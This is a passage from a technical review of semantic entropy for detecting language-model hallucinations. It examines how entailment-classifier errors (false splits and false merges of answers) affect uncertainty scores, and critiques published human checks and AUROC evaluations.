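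A rephrasing counted only if the same classifier found that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. The researchers collected five such rephrasings of each hypothesis. Two people then checked a random sample of 100 and judged 99% of them equivalent to the original. The researchers then replaced the original hypothesis with each rephrasing, left the premise unchanged, and ran the classifier again, which should have given the same label.

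On average across the classifiers, at least one of the five versions changed the label for 12.92% of the MNLI pairs. On two other datasets, SNLI and ANLI, the average was 23.71%. In about half of the MNLI cases, the change was drastic by the paper's stricter measure, which counts switches between entailment and contradiction and any change from neutral. DeBERTa-large, the model closest to the usual choice for semantic entropy, had a rate of 11.5% on MNLI and 13.4% on SNLI. The extra-large version was no better, at 11.5% and 14.7%.

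Arakelyan and colleagues describe the two averages as drops in performance, which makes them sound worse than they are. The 12.92% average is the share of pairs whose label changed under at least one of five rephrasings. The rate for a single rephrasing could be anywhere from 2.6%, if each of those pairs failed only once, to 12.92%, if they failed all five times.

The 23.71% figure also depends heavily on ANLI, which makes up about a quarter of the test items before filtering. The average for SNLI alone was 16.5%, while the three parts of ANLI averaged between 41% and 49%. ANLI is deliberately difficult, and in its second and third parts most of the classifiers were right only about a third of the time to begin with. Many of their correct labels there were probably lucky guesses, which could easily change when the wording did.

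These rates don't measure false splits, because the filter kept only rephrasings that passed the two-way test with their originals. Semantic entropy would have put each of these pairs in the same cluster. The filter discarded the rephrasings that the classifier failed to recognise, which are the ones that would directly cause a false split.

The experiment does show that the classifier's judgements are not transitive. It sometimes predicts that a premise entails a sentence, and that the sentence and its rephrasing entail each other, but not that the premise entails the rephrasing. This happened with at least one rephrasing for 13.4% of MNLI's entailment pairs. An answer could therefore join a cluster or be left out depending on which of two equivalent phrasings the model produced first. Leaving it out would be a false split. False merges are also possible, because for 3.7% of the contradiction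 pairs at least one rephrasing changed the label to entailment.

### Newer data and newer tests

Hypotheses written by language models can give away their labels more often than those written by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral the original SNLI instructions and had them write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on the results. A BERT-based classifier reached 96% accuracy on the GPT-4 data, 91% on the Llama data and 86% on the Mistral data, compared with 72% on the matching part of SNLI.

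The language models made the problem worse by repeating phrases. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. It also seems to have reproduced many of the crowd workers' patterns, since a hypothesis-only classifier trained on human-written sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's sentences, higher than on other human-written ones. Replacing the human writers with a language model is therefore not enough by itself, although these were older models whose output nobody filtered, and a careful team with a current model could probably do better.

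Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tried to reduce the effect of the artifacts during training by giving less weight to pairs whose label was easy to guess from the hypothesis. They trained one model on MNLI and tested it on SICK and JOCI, two datasets whose annotators labelled ready-made pairs instead of writing sentences. With one setting, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 58.4% on SICK and from 41.2% to 48.8% on JOCI, but fell from 76.2% to 71.5% on MNLI. They attribute the fall to the model losing a shortcut that also works on MNLI's test pairs, which have the same artifacts as the training pairs. The sampled answers to be clustered aren't written by annotators either, so it may be worth losing a few points on MNLI to get a classifier that does better elsewhere.

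Liu and colleagues removed the suspicious pairs from the training data. A mild version kept 67% of SNLI's training data and raised an older model's accuracy on hard pairs from 68.2% to 70.9%, but lowered its overall accuracy by 1.4 points. A severe version kept only 4% of the data, and accuracy fell to 62.5% on easy pairs and 53.8% on hard ones. The gap narrowed to 8.7 points only because accuracy fell more on easy pairs than on hard ones.

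McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates. It then scored 100% on HANS, and its MNLI score did not drop. But when they left out some of the templates, BERT sometimes failed on the missing cases. Without the passive examples that were entailments, it scored 0% on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". The remaining passive examples were all non-entailments, so BERT had apparently learned to label passives in general as non-entailments.

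*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) describes a more recent attempt to weaken the shortcut, using a very small model. Giving less weight to easily guessed pairs reduced the model's agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier from 49.85% to 45%, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is weak evidence that the shortcut got weaker, because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only classifier whenever that classifier is right. Mathew reports that classifier's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another.

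The usual DeBERTa classifier is fine-tuned on MNLI without any of these corrections. It has better pretraining than the models in most of these studies, and a recent test suggests that its remaining problem is inconsistency. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) took pairs from SNLI and MNLI and replaced a word that both sentences shared, such as "girl", with another plausible word in both places. This preserves the reasoning and the amount of overlap, so any shortcut that worked on the original pair should still work. They tested DeBERTa and other fine-tuned classifiers, as well as two general-purpose language models, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B.

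Accuracy on the individual variants was close to accuracy on the original pairs. It fell significantly when Zgreabăn and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the model also got a large share of its variants right. The models' mistakes were therefore spread over many pairs that they had seemed to handle correctly. Verb changes caused the most trouble.

Clustering needs this kind of consistency because grouping the answers to one question takes many correct labels. If ten answers all mean the same, comparing the first with each of the other nine in both directions takes 18 runs of the classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly denies entailment in 3% of such runs, and the errors are independent. The chance of getting all 18 right is 0.97¹⁸, or about 58%. For the other 42% of questions, at least one answer would end up in a separate cluster, and the estimated uncertainty would be too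 high.

### Numbers, names and negation

Wrong answers to factual questions often differ from right ones by a single number or name. The standard worry is that a classifier will treat "born in 1912" and "born in 1921" as equivalent because nearly all the words match. With the question placed before each answer, "When was Alan Turing born? 1912" and "When was Alan Turing born? 1921" share five of their six words. The proportion is even higher if the answers are full sentences.

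HANS makes this worry more plausible but doesn't test it, because its hypotheses contain only words from the premise, and "1921" does not occur in "born in 1912". The classifier would falsely merge these answers only if it had learned a looser shortcut, in which entailment becomes more likely as more words match, even if one number is wrong. Training on MNLI might well discourage such a shortcut, since changing a number is an easy way for a crowd worker to write a false sentence.

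Some names fit the HANS pattern more closely. All the words of "George W. Bush" are in "George H. W. Bush", so the overlap rule predicts that the father's name entails the son's. In the other direction, the only new word is the initial "H." Names such as "Paris" and "Rome" share no words, although the repeated question still gives the two texts a lot of overlap. Neither HANS nor MERGE tests changing a name in only one text, because HANS builds the hypothesis from words in the premise and MERGE makes the same replacement in both sentences.

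Classifiers trained on MNLI learn to associate negative words with contradiction. This association correctly separates "It is safe" from "It is not safe", but it could wrongly separate "He never married" from "He stayed single all his life". Mathew reports that small models still had difficulty with both negation and numbers after the corrected training. Those models had 14 million parameters and were trained on photo captions, so the result is weak evidence about DeBERTa.

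Some evidence comes from real answers, but it doesn't isolate a cause. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that DeBERTa missed entailments between very short biographical answers, and Hoche and colleagues found low similarity scores for pairs of correct answers. In both cases, the classifier may be sensitive to wording, its training data may include few question-and-answer strings, or it may be correctly detecting that the longer answer says more. To distinguish these explanations, one could change only a digit, a name or a "not" in sampled answers and run the entailment test in both directions before and after the change.

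## How often do the clusters match human judgement on short answers?

Most of the errors in the previous section come from sentence pairs written for NLI benchmarks. To find out how often an entailment model goes wrong in semantic entropy, someone has to read sampled answers, group those that mean the same, and compare the groups with the program's clusters. Many researchers have used semantic entropy, but few have made this comparison. Kuhn and colleagues made it when they introduced the method. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* made it for questions with many acceptable answers, and *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) made it for questions that people had typed into Google.

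| | Answers | Entailment model | Who labelled them | Match with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | 300 cases each from TriviaQA and CoQA | DeBERTa-large | Number of people not stated | 92.7% and 95.3% |
| *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* | 131 questions, 100 answers each | DeBERTa-V3-base, and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge | One person | 85% and 84% of pairs, on questions with several meanings |
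| Lamb and colleagues | 100 questions, ten answers each | DeBERTa-V2-XXLarge | Claude 4.5, with the researchers reviewing its labels | 94% |

These figures are all fairly high, but they can't be ranked. Judging a single pair of answers correctly is easier than clustering a whole set correctly, and the three checks used different language models, questions and classifiers.

### The original check

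Kuhn and colleagues tested short answers to questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. Correct answers in TriviaQA are mostly single words or very short phrases. CoQA asks a series of questions about a paragraph that the model can read, and its answers vary more in length. A 13-billion-parameter version of OPT, an early open language model, generated the answers. The researchers then labelled by hand whether answers meant the same, and the two-way entailment test agreed with them in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.3% on CoQA. The paper's main text gives 95.5% for CoQA, but that figure isn't possible with 300 cases, because 286 agreements make 95.3% and 287 make 95.7%.

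With 300 cases, chance could move the TriviaQA figure by about three percentage points either way, so the gap between the two datasets may not be real. The paper doesn't report how many people labelled the cases, how often they agreed, or how the cases were chosen.

In a smaller check, the same researchers labelled 100 of the classifier's decisions on CoQA answers sampled at temperature 1.5 and found that only 61% were correct. Many of the answers were nonsensical strings of words taken from the paragraph, and it's unclear what it would mean for two such strings to be equivalent. The low accuracy is therefore probably due as much to the answers as to the classifier. The result does show that clustering accuracy depends not just on DeBERTa but also on the model that writes the answers and on the sampling temperature, so it needs to be checked again when either of these changes.

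Answer length matters too. In the main question-answering experiments in Farquhar and colleagues' *Nature* paper, answers averaged 96 characters, about the length of a sentence. We can't apply Kuhn and colleagues' figures to those experiments, which used longer answers and a different entailment model, GPT-3.5. The *Nature* paper's supplement has a separate evaluation of LLM judges and NLI classifiers.

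### What a single accuracy figure hides

False splits and false merges each have their own rate. The false-split rate is the share of equivalent pairs that the program separates. The false-merge rate is the share of different pairs that it joins. If $q$ is the proportion of pairs that people consider equivalent, $f_{\text{split}}$ the false-split rate and $f_{\text{merge}}$ the false-merge rate, then

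$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - q\,f_{\text{split}} - (1-q)\,f_{\text{merge}}.$$

The same accuracy can therefore come from very different classifiers. An accuracy of 92.7% on 300 pairs means 22 mistakes. Suppose 240 of the pairs were equivalent and 60 were different. If all 22 mistakes were false splits, the classifier would separate 9% of the equivalent pairs and merge none of the different ones. If all 22 were false merges, it would merge 37% of the different pairs and separate none of the equivalent ones. Kuhn and colleagues don't report either rate or the proportion of equivalent pairs.

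In this example, a program that declared every pair equivalent would score 80%. Most CoQA pairs may well be equivalent too. Among ten answers from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, DeBERTa found an average of 1.27 clusters when OPT got the question right and 1.77 when it got it wrong. OPT was right 82.3% of the time, so the overall average was about 1.36, which is possible only if at least 64% of the questions had a single cluster. These counts come from DeBERTa itself and from a larger OPT model than the one in the human check. But if the 300 labelled cases were a random draw, most of them were probably equivalent pairs, and the 95.3% mainly measures how well DeBERTa avoids false splits.

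Errors accumulate when the program clusters a whole set of answers. If each comparison of two answers had a 92.7% chance of being right, and the errors were independent, the nine comparisons needed to group ten equivalent answers would all be right only about half the time (0.927⁹ ≈ 0.51). The real figure is probably higher, since a model often repeats an answer word for word and a classifier should have no trouble with exact copies. Still, a classifier that is right about 93% of the time could put at least one answer in the wrong cluster on many questions.

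### Questions with many acceptable answers

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* compares whole clusterings of answers with a person's. To build its dataset, POTATO, the researchers asked GPT-4-turbo for questions that call for one answer but have several correct ones, such as "Name a continent on Earth". A person removed duplicates and any question with only one correct answer, which left 131. GPT-4o-mini then answered each question 100 times, and a person sorted the answers by meaning.

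This is by far the largest of the three checks, with 13,100 answers, but it depends on one person's judgement, and some of the decisions must have been difficult. One question asks for a piece of classical music by Beethoven. "Für Elise" and "Symphony No. 9" are clearly different answers, but "Ode to Joy", the theme of that symphony's last movement, could be counted as the same answer as the symphony or as a different one. A second annotator would have shown how often reasonable people sort the answers differently.

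The researchers scored each clustering in three ways:

- **Pairwise agreement** is the share of all pairs on which the program and the annotator agree, whether they both join the pair or both separate it.
- **The Fowlkes–Mallows index (FMI)** ignores pairs that both of them separate. It is $\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$, where precision is the share of the program's joined pairs that the annotator also joined, and recall is the share of the annotator's joined pairs that the program also joined.
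- **Normalised mutual information (NMI)** measures how much an answer's cluster in one grouping tells us about its cluster in the other. The usual formula is $2I/(H_1+H_2)$, where $I$ is the information that the two groupings share and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are their entropies.

All three equal 1 for a perfect match, but they punish mistakes differently. Take five answers, "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris", "London" and "It's London", which a person sorts into two groups. The table compares a program that wrongly gives "The capital is Paris" its own cluster with one that puts all five answers together:

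| | Pairwise agreement | FMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "Paris" answer split off | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| All five answers merged | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0 |

When the program merges all the answers into one cluster, it loses all the information about which city the model named, so NMI falls to zero. FMI falls only slightly, because the program still keeps every equivalent pair together.

The POTATO comparison covers DeBERTa, GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, and several methods based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together. DBSCAN groups answers that lie within a chosen radius of one another, and HDBSCAN is a variant that doesn't need a fixed radius.

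| Method | Several meanings: pairwise agreement | FMI | NMI | "One meaning": pairwise agreement | FMI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, without the question | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
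| DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

On questions with several meanings, DeBERTa agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs, so the two disagreed on about 740 per question. The paper doesn't divide these disagreements into false splits and false merges.

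DeBERTa has the best pairwise agreement by 0.01, GPT-4o-mini has the best NMI, and embeddings have the best FMI. Gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little because the standard is only one person's sorting. FMI can also be high when the clustering is poor. DBSCAN with the widest radius has an NMI of 0.27, which suggests that it put most answers in one cluster on many questions, but its FMI is 0.79, only 0.05 below DeBERTa's.

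The comparison also doesn't test the standard semantic entropy procedure, which gives DeBERTa the question along with each pair of answers. Here, GPT-4o-mini saw the question and the answers, but DeBERTa saw only the answers.

### The puzzling "one meaning" column

The last three columns are supposed to cover questions for which the annotator put all 100 answers in one group, but the numbers aren't what we would expect for such questions. If the columns do cover only these questions, every pair is equivalent, and DeBERTa's pairwise agreement of 0.89 would mean that it split 11% of equivalent pairs. This would be the only direct measurement of the false-split rate in any of the three checks.

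When all the answers to a question mean the same thing, no merge can be false, so pairwise agreement is the share $r$ of pairs that the classifier keeps together. Precision is 1 and recall is $r$, so FMI is $\sqrt{r}$. This is larger than $r$ when $r$ is between 0 and 1, so average FMI should be noticeably higher than average pairwise agreement unless nearly every question scores close to 0 or 1. For DeBERTa, both averages are 0.89. To produce that result, the classifier would have had to put all or almost all the answers in one cluster for most questions, and split the answers into about a hundred clusters for nearly all the others.

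The DBSCAN scores are also suspicious for questions whose answers all mean the same. On these questions, NMI is 1 when the program makes a single cluster and 0 when it makes more than one. A wider radius lets the program join more answers, so the average NMI should rise with the radius. Instead, it falls from 0.65 to 0.25, almost exactly as it does for questions with several meanings. We would expect this fall if the program were merging answers that the annotator had kept apart.

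The most likely explanation is that this column is mislabelled or includes questions with several meanings. If so, 0.89 is another overall agreement figure, and the one-in-nine estimate doesn't follow from it.

### Refusals, numbers and dates

Lamb and colleagues give less detail about their scores but more about the errors. They took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and used Llama-3.1-8B to generate ten answers to each. They clustered the answers with DeBERTa-V2-XXLarge, a larger model from the same family as the usual classifier. They then used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 to judge whether each cluster contained only equivalent answers and whether different clusters had different meanings, and reviewed its judgements by hand. They report an accuracy of 94%.

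The paper doesn't define its 94% accuracy. Clustering all the answers correctly for 94 of the 100 questions would be a much better result than judging 94% of pairs correctly, since each question has 45 pairs. The review was also weaker than independent labelling, because people who see a plausible label before deciding are more likely to accept it. The paper doesn't report how many of Claude's labels the researchers changed. The result is best read as evidence that obvious mistakes were rare.

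Most of the mistakes were false splits in which DeBERTa put different ways of saying "I don't know" in separate clusters. Some of these answers were long refusals, and others were remarks such as "I am not sure, but...".

This is the reverse of the problem with refusals described earlier, where ten refusals form one cluster and the model looks certain. Scattering them makes the entropy high, which may be useful to someone who wants to flag questions the model can't answer, but this happens by accident and depends on how varied the refusals are.

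The audit doesn't give an error rate for refusals, because the paper doesn't report how many questions drew them. For example, five questions with wrongly split refusals would give DeBERTa an error rate of 50% if ten questions had received several refusals, but 10% if 50 had. The error rate matters more for chatbots than for these experiments, in which the prompt included ten worked examples to encourage short replies. Without such examples, a chatbot would probably refuse and hedge at greater length and in more varied ways.

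Lamb and colleagues also found that NLI classifiers often failed to recognise "20" and "twenty" as the same answer. The classifiers had trouble with different date formats too, and often matched dates that were close but different, such as "20th December 1988" and "19/12/1988". These false matches suggest that a classifier sometimes overlooks a small change in a number, a possibility raised in the previous section. The paper gives no counts of these errors.

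The researchers dealt with these problems by converting number words to digits and putting dates into a standard year-month-day format before clustering. The audited clusters presumably benefited from this preprocessing. If so, the 94% reflects DeBERTa's performance with preprocessing, and it should do worse on raw answers to questions about quantities and dates.

### Short answers in medicine

Clustering is likely to be harder in specialist fields such as medicine, where diagnoses that share most of their words can call for different treatment. Different names for the same disease can also have no words in common. Training on MNLI, which includes text from travel guides and telephone calls, does little to prepare a classifier for either case.

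In one radiology study, the choice of which questions to discard depended on clusters that nobody had checked. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, gave 706 medical images, each with a question, to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each model answered every question 15 times and then judged which of its own answers entailed one another. The researchers discarded questions with high entropy and measured accuracy on the rest. At the stricter of two thresholds, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 of the 706 questions remained.

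A medical student trained by two senior radiologists checked whether the answers were correct, and the radiologists decided the uncertain cases. The paper reports no similar check of the clusters. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that the models' errors in judging equivalence could distort the entropy, especially for subtle clinical statements, and suggest using a separate entailment model validated for clinical text.

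The rise in accuracy shows that the clusters contain useful information, but not how many of them are wrong. With GPT-4o, the stricter threshold kept 114 of 125 questions about the type of scan but only 11 of 125 about what was abnormal in the image. The model may have been guessing, since it got only 13.6% of the abnormality questions right. But there are many ways to describe an abnormality and only a few standard names for a type of scan, so false splits may also have caused some of the rejections. Wrongly separating three answers from twelve that agree would be enough to reject a question at this threshold. Someone would have to read the clusters to tell guessing from false splits.

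The study can't explain why the looser threshold kept only 27 of the 125 abnormality questions for GPT-4o but 75 for GPT-4.1, when the two models were about equally accurate on them. Wienholt and colleagues suggest that some models vary their answers more than others at the same temperature. However, each model also clustered its own answers, so GPT-4o could have given equally varied answers and been stricter about which ones matched. Having both models cluster the same answers, and comparing the results with a radiologist's grouping, would separate these explanations.

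Kuhn and colleagues checked their automatic grading by hand on 200 answers from each dataset, and it matched human judgement 96% of the time on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. The grading judged whether an answer matched the reference answer, not whether two sampled answers matched each other, so these figures don't measure how accurate the clusters are. Lamb and colleagues also report that DeBERTa's two-way test agreed with a string-matching method 91% of the time when both graded answers against the reference. No person labelled the answers in that comparison, so the two methods could have made some of the same mistakes.

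### What a better check would report

The most useful improvement would be to report the false-split and false-merge rates separately, with the number of pairs behind each. This requires enough pairs that people judge the same and enough that they judge different. If a check includes 60 pairs that people judge different and the program merges none, the true false-merge rate could still be as high as about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 such pairs with no mistakes. A random sample from an easy dataset may contain very few pairs that people judge different, so researchers would need to look for them deliberately, particularly among wrong answers that resemble right ones.

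They would also need to treat questions, rather than pairs, as the units of evidence. POTATO has almost 650,000 pairs of answers but only 131 questions. If a classifier wrongly separates two common phrasings, the same mistake can appear in hundreds of pairs from one question. Reporting how many questions have entirely correct clusters, alongside the two error rates, would show whether mistakes are spread across many questions or concentrated in a few.

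At least two people should label the answers without seeing the program's clusters or anyone else's labels. Their rate of agreement would show how much accuracy to expect from the program. They would also need instructions on whether answers that differ only in detail have the same meaning, because that determines whether the program is wrong to separate the BSkyB answers "1998" and "1 October 1998". For medical answers, at least one labeller should be a clinician.

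Reporting results separately for numbers, dates, names, negations, hedges and refusals would show users which answers need special handling. For example, if the classifier fails to match "twenty" with "20", users can easily convert one to the other before clustering. An evaluation could also compute each question's entropy from both the classifier's clusters and the human ones, since some clustering mistakes barely change the score and others change whether the answer is judged uncertain.

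Kuhn and colleagues released their hand-labelled answers along with their code, so it would take very little work to run a current classifier on them and count the false splits and false merges separately.

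## How do clustering mistakes affect uncertainty scores and hallucination detection?

A clustering mistake matters to a user only if it changes the score enough to change how the answer is handled. The change in score for a single question is easy to calculate. The effect on hallucination detection is harder to determine, because benchmarks only measure how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and scores based on incorrect clusters can sometimes do that well.

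### What one mistake does to the score

With ten samples, discrete semantic entropy should be 0 if all the answers mean the same thing. Wrongly splitting one answer into its own cluster raises the score to 0.325. If the answers divide evenly between two meanings, the score should be ln 2, or 0.693, and wrongly merging the two groups lowers it to 0.

A short formula covers every mistake of this kind. Suppose a cluster contains a share $p$ of the samples, and the program breaks it into two parts with fractions $a$ and $1-a$ of its answers. The entropy rises by

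$$\Delta = p\,\big[-a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a)\big],$$

and merging two such parts lowers it by the same amount.

| Correct groups | Program's clusters | Correct score | Computed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 and 1 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 10 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 5 and 5 | 5, 4 and 1 | 0.693 | 0.943 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Ten single answers | One pair and eight single answers | 2.303 | 2.164 |

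Mistakes in large clusters change the uncertainty score the most. Splitting one answer from a group of ten adds 0.325, but splitting a group of two adds only 0.139. False splits therefore distort the score most when the model answers consistently. The model usually gets those questions right, so the typical result is a false alarm. False merges distort the score most when they join two large groups, which typically leads to a missed error.

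Nine samples of "Paris" and one of "London" get the same score, 0.325. A threshold that flags this real disagreement will also flag ten equivalent answers when one of them is wrongly put in its own cluster.

In the probability-weighted version, the error in the score depends on how probable the misplaced answer is. If one answer has 40% of the rescaled probability, putting it in its own cluster raises the score from 0 to 0.673, about twice the increase in the discrete version.

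### How often ten equivalent answers stay together

To group ten equivalent answers correctly, the two-way test must match each of the other nine with the first. If it matches equivalent pairs 95% of the time and its errors are independent, all nine comparisons succeed with probability 0.95⁹, or 0.63. In another 30% of cases, exactly one answer fails to match, which gives an uncertainty score of 0.325. The average score is about 0.13, when it should be 0.

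The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because models often repeat an answer word for word, and the classifier gives the same label every time it compares the same two strings. Repetition therefore makes mistakes rarer but larger. Suppose the ten samples are six copies of "Paris" and four of "It's Paris". Only one comparison is in doubt, so the answers stay together 95% of the time instead of 63%. But if the classifier gets that comparison wrong, the samples split six to four and the score rises to 0.673.

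All nine comparisons also use the first answer. If that answer is unusually long or oddly worded, it may match none of the others, which then form a separate cluster.

### How much the order matters

Because the classifier's judgements aren't always transitive, the score can depend on which answer comes first. In the earlier example, where A matches B and B matches C but A doesn't match C, the four orders that start with A or C give an entropy of 0.637, and the two that start with B give 0.

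With ten samples, a single vague answer can decide the result. Suppose five samples give one full date, four give a different date in the same year, and one gives only the year. Under the non-defeating rule, the year matches both dates. If the year comes first, all ten answers end up in one cluster and the score is 0. In any other order, the two dates form separate clusters and the score is 0.67 or 0.69. A random order puts the year first 10% of the time, and the detector would then rate a model whose answers are split between two dates as completely certain.

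*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) avoids sensitivity to answer order by not clustering. The method takes the model's answer at temperature 0 as a fixed anchor and compares every other answer only with that one. The choice of anchor still matters, since an anchor of "2000" would agree with both "1 January 2000" and "2 February 2000". For methods that do cluster, shuffling the same ten answers several times and recomputing the score each time shows how much the order matters, and requires no new samples from the language model.

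### Small samples hide some false splits

Entropy computed from a small sample tends to be too low, even with perfect clusters, because the sample misses rare meanings. If a model chooses among ten answers with equal probability, the true entropy is 2.30, but the average estimate from ten samples is 1.77. If it gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that all ten samples agree, which makes the score 0.

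*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compared scores from ten samples with scores from 100 for five models and four datasets. The discrepancy was largest on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset whose questions can have up to 15 reference answers. The mean squared error there was between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model, so a typical ten-sample score was off by about 1.3 or 1.4. The highest possible score with ten samples is 2.30. Some of the discrepancy may come from clustering, since the 100-sample scores also depend on automatic clusters, and a false split is more likely among 100 answers than among ten.

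False splits raise the score and small samples lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Taking more samples reduces the second error, which makes the effect of false splits easier to see. With the same 95% recognition rate and independent errors as before, a model whose answers all have the same meaning gets an average score of 0.13 with ten samples. With a very large number of samples, the score settles at about 0.21 because 5% of the answers still fall outside the main cluster.

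Statistical corrections for small samples can increase the error that a false split causes. The standard correction, borrowed from ecology, uses the number of clusters that contain only one answer to estimate how many meanings the sample missed. A false split often creates such a cluster. For ten equivalent answers with one split off, the correction raises the score from 0.325 to 0.526. Even so, the corrected scores were closer to the 100-sample values than the uncorrected ones for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The correction therefore seems worth using, but it works best with a classifier that rarely makes false splits.

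### Why good detection doesn't prove good clusters

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers to each question, and they all mean the same thing when it is right but split evenly between two meanings when it is wrong. With perfect clusters, the uncertainty score is 0 when the model is right and 0.693 when it is wrong, so AUROC is 1. If the classifier mistakenly puts one of every ten equivalent answers in its own cluster, the score when the model is right rises to 0.325. AUROC is still 1, even though the clusters are wrong for every question the model got right.

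Clustering mistakes can improve detection. If a model's ten samples always agree in meaning, whether they are right or wrong, perfect clustering would give every question a score of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. But suppose the model writes longer answers when it is wrong, and the classifier tends to split long answers. It might split 40% of the wrong sets and 10% of the right ones, which would raise AUROC to 0.65. The score would then be a crude measure of length, useful only while wrong answers were longer. If right answers were longer and the split rates were reversed, AUROC would fall to 0.35.

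Question difficulty can have a similar effect. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* used semantic entropy to detect a small model's errors on artificial arithmetic problems, with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.839 and 0.830 without running any model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, semantic entropy scored 0.871, while a difficulty measure based on the number of steps in the reference solution scored 0.649. Only the GSM8K result shows that semantic entropy adds much information beyond question difficulty.

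The two arithmetic runs used the same 96 questions and the same models, but the AUROC for semantic entropy changed by 0.037 between them only because the model produced new samples. Variation of this size could easily hide small differences between entailment models.

### When the grader makes the same mistakes

To compute AUROC, researchers first have to decide which answers are right. Usually a grading program compares each answer with a reference answer, which also requires judging whether two texts mean the same thing. If both the grader and the entailment model fail to recognise wordy versions of an answer, a correct but wordy answer gets a high uncertainty score and the label "wrong". The evaluation then counts this as a successfully detected error, even though the answer was right.

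Farquhar and colleagues ran some risk of this because they used GPT-3.5 for clustering and a related model, GPT-4, for grading, with similar prompts. They checked the grades against human judgement, which makes a large effect less likely.

Other graders are much cruder. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as correct if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of a reference answer. Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in each of a set of correct answers, and found that a general-purpose encoder still gave the original and altered versions an average similarity of 0.91. The two papers may have used different encoders, but a cut-off of 0.85 could let through many answers that are wrong in just one important word.

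On these labels, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.595 across seven pooled datasets. A separate measure of cluster entropy had an AUROC of 0.281, which means answers labelled correct usually had higher entropy than those labelled wrong. That is the opposite of what the method predicts. The reversal is strong enough to suggest a problem with the labels or with how the measure was computed, so the 0.595 is weak evidence about semantic entropy.

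Mittal and Mittal (2026, *Does the Ranking Hold?*) found a grading failure by checking whether the models' measured accuracy was believable. Their automatic grader for TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, marked about 60% of the answers from two small models as correct, but published figures for such models are below 30%. All four detectors they tested had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59 on that dataset.

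Their main results, on TriviaQA, seem to have the opposite problem. The grader, which looked for exact matches or shared words, marked only 6% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers correct. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, report 64.2% for the same model and dataset, with a language model as the grader. Mittal and Mittal compressed their models to four bits, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. More likely, their grader marked many correct answers wrong because they were full sentences. If so, the AUROCs partly measure how well the detectors pick out tersely worded answers.

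### How well semantic entropy detects errors

The table compares semantic entropy with a simpler score from the same study that doesn't use an entailment model.

| Study | Questions | AUROC of semantic entropy | Simpler score | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Five datasets | 0.790 | Entropy over word sequences | 0.691 |
| Phillips and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.826 | Average token probability | 0.646 |
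| | BioASQ | 0.760 | Average token probability | 0.662 |
| | MedicalQA | 0.702 | Average token probability | 0.622 |
| *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* | GSM8K | 0.871 | Average token probability | 0.647 |
| *OpenHalDet* | Eight question-answering datasets | 0.59–0.66 | Entropy over word sequences | 0.63–0.70 |
| | Two maths datasets | 0.51–0.62 | Entropy over word sequences | 0.65–0.83 |
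| Mittal and Mittal | TriviaQA | 0.691 and 0.892 | Word overlap between samples | 0.836 and 0.873 |
| Bera and colleagues | Seven pooled datasets | 0.595 | Token-level entropy | 0.544 |

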